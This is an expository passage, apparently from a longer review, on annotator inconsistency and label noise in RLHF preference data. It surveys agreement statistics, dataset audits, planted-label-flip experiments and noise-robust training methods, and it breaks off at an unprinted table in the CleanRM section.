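Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa subtracts this kind of luck. With $a$ for the observed agreement and $c$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Then $c$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

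If both annotators pick the longer answer 80% of the time, an auditor who codes their choices as "longer" and "shorter" gets $c$ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa drops to 0.06. Nearly all of their agreement could come from a shared preference for length. An auditor who codes the choices as "left" and "right" would miss this, because the longer answer appears equally often on each side.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use a person's stored preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. That doesn't make the annotators unreliable, because there was almost nothing to reject and the check couldn't show whether they would have rejected the same things.

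For *Aya Model*, the 67.4% agreement corresponds to an average kappa of 0.38. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had people choose the better of two research proposals, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that handles more than two annotators, was only 0.238. When two-way choices are evenly split, the multiplier in the table is one over kappa, so a value of 0.238 would mean about four times as many labels.

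### The same person, asked twice

Disagreement between annotators reflects both individual unreliability and differences in taste. Test-retest consistency isolates the unreliability, because an annotator with settled tastes should make the same choice when shown the same options again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about someone, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were consistent in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight (59%), which could easily be chance, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). With so few people and pairs, the overall figure could be off by ten points or more in either direction.

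The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. Developers who train on comparisons often discard how strong each preference is. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a choice between two responses for the reward model, so a preference the annotator might soon reverse counted as much as a firm one.

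People in this small study agreed with their own earlier judgments about as often as annotators for *HREF* agreed with one another. This suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators doesn't come from stable differences in taste, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

People can be inconsistent even within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots at once, rank them, and score each one out of 100. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking. Behavioural measures, such as which chatbot a person wrote to first or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, though people may write more to a chatbot for reasons other than liking it.

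Annotators may also fail to notice when their own choice is recorded wrongly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) ran 200 trials with 50 online participants, presenting the rejected answer as the one the participant had picked. Thirty-nine participants missed all four of the swaps they saw. Some still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Participants may have had a preference and then forgotten which unfamiliar text they chose, but the result suggests that asking annotators to review their own labels would catch few slips.

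Annotators may answer narrower questions more consistently. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. When they rated similarity of meaning alone, they gave the same rating in 19 of 24 cases.

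### An audit of two public datasets

Few public datasets can be used to check an annotator's consistency, because annotators rarely judged the same item twice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worked around this by searching two datasets for cases where an annotator had scored the same or nearly the same item twice.

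In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges that the dataset covers only English and annotators from the United States, and that it contains ratings of prompts rather than of a model's answers. Neither dataset consists of the pairwise choices most RLHF uses.

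Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then paired prompts with similar vectors, using a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They called a pair inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. They put more weight on the median annotator, who was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

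The 19.9% is a safer figure than the 56.4%, and the two don't fit together well. An appendix reports that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent at the same PRISM cut-off, and the median probably comes from that much larger pool. The larger pool may include different answers to the same prompt. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which alone could supply as many as 48,066 pairs. Someone who gives one of those answers 80 and another 40 is stating a preference, which shouldn't count as inconsistency.

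The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because it is based on seven pairs of prompts and only three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, the researchers consider one prompt more harmful, so an annotator can be right to rate the two 15 points apart. Those four pairs account for roughly two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies, but annotators clearly rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful in only 31 of their judgments on them.

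The three equivalent pairs give cleaner evidence: annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across all annotators, the first wording averaged 80 and the second 65, which means the wording shifted many annotators' scores in the same direction.

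#### Four kinds of response

To find out what lay behind the inconsistent PRISM scores, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which one person had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt. They read these cases and sorted them into four types:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases), where the annotator has no real opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
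- Constructed preferences (14 cases), where the annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases), where the task went wrong. A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1, so the annotator probably didn't read it properly one of those times.
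- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). An annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

One proposal is to drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences as they answer, fix the task where it fails, and train on genuine preferences.

The categories are useful, but 44 cases can't show how common each one is. All 44 were chosen for being inconsistent, and the sorting depended on the researchers' view of which topics people can have opinions about. They judged that nobody could hold a stable preference about a greeting, which would explain why all 18 cases with generic content were classed as non-attitudes. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some of these scores may come from people who never moved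 it.

#### Inconsistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient, whereas random inconsistency would only add noise. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

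The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and an annotator's ratio correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics, education and other recorded traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent annotators by recruiting based on those traits.

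However, this ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a worried question about self-harm as less harmful than a request for methods will have a higher ratio than one who rates everything on the subject 95, and will also look more lenient on average. Some of what the paper calls inconsistency may therefore come from annotators carefully distinguishing between prompts.

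The reversed verdicts are also hard to interpret because there is no answer key to check them against. In the appendix's simulation, panels of five annotators voted on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from mixed panels on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

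#### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical models, such as those that give each annotator an error rate, can't handle all this, because the four types need different remedies and a leniency bias isn't symmetric noise. Their argument is fair, but the researchers had to read the content to tell a non-attitude from a constructed preference. A developer with a million labels would need to automate this.

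The paper reports that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that these inconsistencies varied with content and wording. A few inattentive annotators therefore can't be the whole explanation, although careful annotators may still have had brief lapses, which is a natural reading of the "Hello" scores.

They answer the objection that such checks cost too much by arguing that a developer can repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, which adds 5–10% to the work. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 70% could easily score 60% or 80%, so the check would identify very unreliable annotators but couldn't rank the rest. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect the finished models.

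### Noise rates without repeated labels

Most datasets have only one label per comparison. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, still estimated the noise in five public datasets, using a software tool called Cleanlab. The method is to train a classifier on part of the data, use it to predict the labels on the rest, and flag recorded labels that contradict its confident predictions. The share of labels flagged is the estimated noise rate.

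| Dataset | Who labelled it | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

The finding that almost half the labels in SHP are wrong is hard to take at face value because Pan and colleagues define a sample as one prompt with one answer, not as a comparison. Their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, twice its 160,800 training comparisons, so each comparison apparently became one "good" and one "bad" answer. The classifier then has to predict whether an answer won without the competing answer as input.

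Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of excellent answers and always pick the slightly better one. The classifier then sees 200 excellent answers, 100 of them labeled "bad", and will contradict about half of the labels even though nobody made a mistake. Pairs of Reddit comments that both attracted votes are probably close to this situation. The three datasets with low estimates come with absolute ratings, such as how helpful or harmful an answer is, which a classifier can predict from the answer alone. The gap between 4% and 48% is therefore probably due more to the form of the labels than to how careful the annotators were.

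The agreement figures also suggest that fewer than 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are random flips. If 39% were, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, which implies a flip rate near 25%. Flagged labels can still help a developer decide what to recheck, such as comparisons where the winning answer looks bad. But the classifier that flags them will miss any bias it has learned from the data, because the biased labels will match its predictions.

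When several people judge each comparison, a developer can estimate their reliability from their disagreements. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, showing how often that person answers A, B or "tie" for each possible true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates the tables from it, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until neither changes much. Annotators who often agree with reliable annotators get high scores, and comparisons on which reliable annotators agree get more weight in training.

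This method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device rather than a claim that one answer is objectively right, but the calculation still treats it as fact. If four annotators like long answers and a fifth likes short ones, the fifth will appear unreliable, however carefully that person reads. The method will also treat any bias that all five share as part of the true preference.

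### Why annotators disagree

Careless mistakes are common enough that researchers routinely remove them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement in *HREF*. Its annotators had degrees, approval ratings above 99%, and scores of at least nine out of ten on a qualifying test of easy pairs. They still agreed only 67% of the time on the real task, presumably because those pairs were closer in quality.

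Unclear instructions produce disagreement even among attentive people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each will be consistent on a retest, so repeating items won't reveal the problem, but interviewing annotators might. Hate speech research has had the same problem. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes datasets in which identical tweets have different labels, and cites a recommendation to give annotators guidelines with clear examples. If disagreement falls after a developer clarifies the instructions, at least part of it came from the wording.

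Better instructions should not remove disagreements that come from real differences in outlook. Much of the evidence on these differences also comes from hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people of different ages and personalities used the rating questions in systematically different ways. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) cites a study in which labels from 39 crowdworkers differed significantly from those of 72 scholars, and other work in which crowdworkers with strong opinions gave biased labels. People probably disagree more about what counts as hateful than about which of two recipes is clearer, so these results may overstate the role of values in everyday comparisons.

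*PRISM-X* tests this more directly with chatbots. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another that also learned a separate profile for each person. If lasting individual tastes explained most disagreement, people should have clearly preferred the personalized model. After seeing the first answers, they chose it in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model in 28.5%. After full conversations, there was no statistically significant difference in how often each model came first. However, the average participant in the original dataset had given only about 46 ratings, and both models were small, so the study could have missed a larger effect.

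Annotators can also be inconsistent because they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked again later, were close to random. People without an opinion still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the results shift when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Annotators may do the same when they have no preference between two responses. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so alike in content that any choice between them would be noisy. Letting annotators declare a tie, as *HREF* does, means they don't have to choose.

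Of these causes, careless slips and guesses are the closest to randomly flipped labels, which can be averaged out by collecting more labels. If all annotators misread an instruction in the same way, they create a bias that more labels won't remove.

### Fatigue, mood and drift

A flip rate measured early in a project may not hold later. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, and looked for "autopilot", where an annotator gives the same label many times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Long runs became more common for two of the three annotators from the fifth batch on, and kappa fell most steeply in the same batches.

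Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could batches with less varied texts. If three labels are equally common and in random order, runs of the same label have an average length of 1.5. If 60% of a batch deserves one label and the rest is evenly split, the average rises to 1.8 even when annotators stay attentive. Three annotators are also too few to show how common the pattern is, and choosing between two long answers is a different task from labelling sentiment.

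Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that working for long periods under stressful conditions can bias annotators as well as tire them, leading them to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Many annotators work for the same contractors, on similar schedules and with similar material, so this bias could affect a large group at once.

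In a hypothetical example, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who choose the validating answer 15 percentage points more often. Two answers that would otherwise be chosen equally often then split 53 to 47, which gives the validating answer a reward bonus of 0.12. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply that answer's odds by 3.3. Shared conditions also reduce the value of a large workforce. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much independent information as about 48 people.

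The framework offers definitions, five predictions, a procedure for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no data of its own. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and they rely on general psychology for the effect of mood on judgment. Their example assumes a correlation between RLHF annotators that nobody has yet measured.

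The planned pilot would only check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, so it wouldn't test the hypothesis either. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers used GPT-4o to judge the new comparisons. The hypothesis's most direct prediction about annotators is that they favour validating answers more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies keep private. An auditor with these records could look for drift within each person's working session, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If there were no drift, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

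What people say they want from a chatbot seems to change much more slowly. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied, even though the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. People may agree easily with their own words, however, and 47% edited theirs, mostly lightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

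## Experiments that plant errors in the labels

Researchers can use audits to estimate how often annotators make mistakes, but not how the mistakes affect a trained system, because nobody has the correct labels to compare with. To measure that effect, they can treat a reward function as correct and use it to label pairs of outputs. They then flip a known share of the labels, train on them, and score the resulting policy with the original function, called the gold reward. If policies trained on flipped labels score lower than policies trained on clean ones, the flips caused the difference.

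The more closely the planted errors resemble real annotators' errors, the better the results apply to real annotators. In writing tasks, the gold reward is also usually a learned model with its own errors.

### Simulated teachers for robot tasks

Simulated robots suit this design because someone has already written a reward function for each task. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, used two tasks in which a simulated body learns to walk and two in which a robot arm handles objects. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of behaviour by their total gold reward. The ideal teacher always picks the higher total, and five others each depart from it in one way:

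- The stochastic teacher chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of its answers, whatever the pair.
- The myopic teacher gives each moment 10% less weight than the next, so something that happened ten steps before the end counts for only 35%.
- The skipping teacher declines to judge when both clips are poor.
- The "equal" teacher declares a tie when the totals are close.

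Lee and colleagues ran two training methods ten times each, one of them an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' loop. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. By the label multiplier given earlier, a set of labels with 10% flipped should be worth as much as a clean set 64% of its size. Errors may do more harm in this setting because a policy trained on bad early labels also produces the clips that the teacher judges next.

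On the harder of the two walking tasks, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties produced better policies than the ideal teacher. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips seems to help the reward model little, even when the choice is right, which is a reason to let annotators declare ties.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common defence against bad labels, but it didn't help. Smoothing replaces "A won" with something like "A won with 90% probability". On average, this has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels. It stops the reward model from becoming overconfident, but it further shrinks the margin between good and bad answers, which the flipped labels have already reduced.

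### Flipped labels for language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, applied the design to two text tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each task, they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. The policy, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they paired at random to give four comparisons per prompt.

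The study corrupted the gold labels with three types of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature, and a higher temperature makes choices less predictable. Gaussian noise imitates a flawed reward model by adding a normally distributed error to each answer's score before the higher-scoring answer is chosen. The study tuned each type until the labels contradicted the gold reward at a chosen rate, from 5% to 50%, and then trained the policy by DPO.

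The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward scored the trained policy's answer above the starting policy's. A win rate of 50% means that training brought no improvement. At noise rates below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the policy slightly worse.

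The mathematics of random flips predicts a curve of this shape. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training prompts for summarisation, they had about 372,000 comparisons. These are equivalent, by the label multiplier, to about 60,000 clean ones at a noise rate of 30%, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. A few thousand clean comparisons can still improve a small summariser, which would explain why training helped even then. A developer who starts with 10,000 comparisons would probably reach the steep part of the curve at a lower noise rate.

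Later work tends to quote only the steep part of the curve. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites the result as a 30% loss of performance from 10% more flips. The agreement rates in audits imply flip rates of roughly 13% to 25%, where the curve is much flatter.

#### Regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues tested whether more cautious training helps when labels are bad. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made the summaries worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. The KL result makes sense for random flips, because they already make the policy move too little.

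Gao and colleagues got better results by keeping only the pairs whose two answers had clearly different gold scores. At a confidence threshold of 80%, this removed more than half of the data and still improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, since both kinds of error fall mostly on close pairs. The filter didn't help with random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. Thresholds near 99% left too little data. A developer couldn't copy this filter exactly, because it uses the gold reward itself to measure the gap between two answers.

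### Whether the type of error matters

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at the same rate, and concluded that only the rate matters. But two of the types, stochastic and Gaussian, are nearly identical. In both, the chance of a wrong label follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two scores, and the two curves almost coincide when their error rates match. The experiment in effect compared flips spread evenly across all pairs with flips concentrated on pairs with close scores.

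It also counted as noise some of the randomness that reward models rely on to learn that two answers are close. At a temperature of 1, the stochastic annotator behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, yet the published settings imply that it would contradict the gold reward on a little over 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs.

The more important limit is that none of the three types of error consistently favours one kind of answer. A real reward model that overrates long answers will overrate nearly all of them, so a policy can learn to write longer ones. With Gaussian errors, each answer gets its own independent error, so a policy has no pattern to learn. The finding is therefore good evidence about random error but no evidence about systematic bias.

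Xu and colleagues got a very different result when the errors followed a pattern. They scored each pair on features such as the length of its answers, and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. They trained a policy with one billion parameters on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers differ sharply in style. With 10% of the labels flipped, the win rate of ordinary DPO fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, where the two answers are more alike, it fell from 67% to 60%.

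Flips that fall on a recognisable group of pairs are harder to average out. If 10% of labels flip at random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one everywhere, but if the flips all fall on one group, every label in that group is wrong and a policy can learn the wrong style for it. This can't fully explain the collapse, because a policy that kept its 87% win rate on nine tenths of the prompts and lost all the rest would still have won 78% overall. The damage must have spread to other prompts, or the small model became unstable in training.

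Individual figures from this experiment also need some caution, because the win rate of ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback was higher with 30% of labels flipped (65%) than with 20% flipped (56%).

### Four kinds of remedy

Researchers have proposed many ways to train on unreliable labels. The methods differ in what a developer has to know in advance and in how realistically they have been tested.

| Remedy | Labels in the tests | Size of the models |
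|---|---|---|
| Correct for an assumed flip rate | Planted flips, and public datasets as found | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Let the flip rate depend on the item | Mostly planted flips | 1 to 8 billion |
| Estimate each annotator's reliability | Real disagreement between annotators, public datasets as found, and planted flips | 7 to 8 billion (0.5 billion for the planted flips) |
| Anchor on a few clean labels | Planted flips only | Reward models of 8 to 70 billion, policies of 8 billion |

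### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Training can allow for random flips by using the earlier formula for recorded labels. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ of being the better answer, and $e$ is the assumed flip rate, training maximises $(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$ instead of $p$. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers works this way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, applied the idea to both reward models and DPO. With $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the recorded winner and loser, their loss is, up to a constant,

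$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The difference shows when a label strongly contradicts the model's scores. If the model scores the recorded winner five points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes the gap towards the label with a force of 0.99. The corrected loss, with an assumed flip rate of 20%, pushes with a force of only 0.02. Its largest pushes are on pairs with similar scores. This protects a correct model from wrong labels, but if the model learned a wrong preference early on, the corrected loss also gives little weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

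The main tests flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in human datasets that already contained mistakes. GPT-5 then compared the trained models with their starting points. These are the win rates for a Llama model with three billion parameters:

| Loss | Dialogue, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | Summaries, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
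| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Loss above | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

Ordinary DPO again lost more when planted flips rose from 20% to 40% than when they rose from zero to 20%. On summaries with no planted flips, the corrected loss beat ordinary DPO by 14 points. Much of that lead may come from ordinary DPO pushing the gap between the two answers too far, rather than from the correction repairing mistakes already in the data. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap and has no model of flips, did just as well there. The comparison at 40% is better evidence for the correction, because IPO had dropped 17 points by then and the corrected loss only 9.

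Developers don't know the flip rate, but Wang, Liu and colleagues proved that overestimating it does no harm, assuming that one answer in every pair is truly better and that everyone would pick it if they made no mistakes. When people really disagree, correcting for too high a flip rate can erase a minority's preference. If 70% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will infer that 83% prefer A, and one who assumes 40% will infer that everyone does.

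Corrections can also make results worse when the errors aren't planted. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons based on UltraFeedback prompts, without adding flips. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. After adjusting for length, ordinary DPO won 40.8% of comparisons and Chowdhury and colleagues' correction won 37.3%. When the true flip rate is low or uneven, the variance the correction adds may outweigh the error it removes.

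### Letting the flip rate depend on the item

Annotators presumably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from three features: the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model currently scores them. Training alternates between updating this estimate and updating the policy. A pair has no effect on the policy when its estimated flip rate is exactly one half, and above one half, training pushes the policy towards the answer the annotator rejected.

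With 40% of the labels in HH_Golden flipped, the method raised the small model's win rate from 27% to 79%. It ranked 99% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 59% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, also with 40% of the labels flipped, it raised the win rate from 56% to 69% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35% to 59% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The test favoured the method because the flips came from a formula of the same form as the one the method fits, although Xu and colleagues restricted the method to the length features to make the match less exact. With no planted flips, the method left the small model's win rate on UltraFeedback unchanged at 67% and raised its win rate on HH_Golden by less than two points.

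The method also can't represent a preference for long answers. Its length features are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them, which stay the same whichever answer is longer. The tired annotators in the earlier example make more mistakes when the short answer is better than when the long one is, but the method would estimate the same flip rate in both cases, and the bias would remain.

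Another approach is to look for doubtful labels in real human data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and averaged their outputs. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the answer that the human label rejected, even though the models had been trained on those labels. On separate validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16% of the time where the average most strongly opposed it, and 96% of the time where the average most strongly supported it. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the data where the average most strongly opposed the labels did worse than chance.

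The researchers took this as a reason to flip or soften such labels. The agreement with GPT-4 suggests that many of them are mistakes. The below-chance result is weaker evidence, because a model trained on labels selected for contradicting the majority will learn the opposite of what the majority prefers. Labels from people with unusual tastes would also fall into this group.

### Learning which annotators to trust

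Huang and colleagues tested RGPO, their method for estimating each annotator's error rates, on two datasets with real disagreement among annotators. One was MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 people. The other was a part of HelpSteer2 that keeps the separate ratings for each answer.

When five equally reliable people split 3 to 2, RGPO gives the pair a weight of 0.51 at the standard setting, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. It also drops the pairs it classes as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under a simple vote.

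On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and a Qwen model's from 50.8% to 52.0%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the Llama model gained three points and the Qwen model lost one. Some of the benefit comes from discarding unclear pairs. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped the comparisons in which annotators had reported the least confidence, the Llama model gained about half as much on Arena-Hard.

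The HelpSteer2 results are less encouraging. Training the Llama model on those labels with DPO lowered its length-adjusted win rate from 30.3% to 28.8%, while using RGPO instead raised it only slightly, to 31.8%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify the annotator behind each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated the first rating of every answer as one annotator's work, the second as another's, and so on. They found some systematic differences between these positions, but the ratings in a single position may come from different people.

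Cao and colleagues' method needs only one label per comparison, because it uses the policy's own opinion as a second witness. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded winner, and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability, the label is correct with probability

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

If an annotator is right 90% of the time and the policy gives the recorded winner a 20% chance, $w$ is 0.69 and training still mostly follows the annotator. At a 5% chance, $w$ falls to 0.32 and training favors the other response. An annotator's reliability is then the average of $w$ over that person's labels.

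Cao and colleagues tested this on both planted and real errors. In tests with planted flips and a half-billion-parameter model, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones, including when one simulated annotator was much worse than the other. On MultiPref, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

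The size of the gain depends on the reliability assumed at the start of training, which a developer would have to guess. In a separate test on comparisons from UltraFeedback prompts, the Mistral model went from 28.5% to 35.5% when training started from 0.9, but reached only about 31% when it started from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. The method also relies on the policy to assess the labels, so if the policy shares its annotators' bias, their biased labels will be treated as correct.

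Tests on real disagreement also have a weakness, because nobody knows the true labels. If an AI judge scores the answers higher, we still can't tell whether the method removed mistakes or the preferences of people who disagree with the majority.

### Anchoring on a few clean labels

A developer generally can't work out from noisy labels alone how the flip rate varies from item to item, because a wrong label looks the same as an unusual but correct one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume in *CleanRM* that the developer also has a small set of trustworthy labels, equal to 5% of the training data. Each label marks a single answer as good or bad, like a user's thumbs-up, so the method doesn't yet apply to comparisons.

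CleanRM gives each answer two flip rates. Write $\mu$ for the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and $\nu$ for the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If $r$ is the recorded label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the repaired label is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Over many flips, these values average exactly 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. CleanRM finds the rates by adjusting them until the repaired labels match the clean labels on similar answers. It measures the mismatch by optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss like Chowdhury and colleagues', but with two rates for each answer. Because the two rates can differ, the method could in principle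 represent annotators who mark bad answers as good because they are long.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels with a probability that varied from answer to answer, then measured how well the reward model predicted clean test labels. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.
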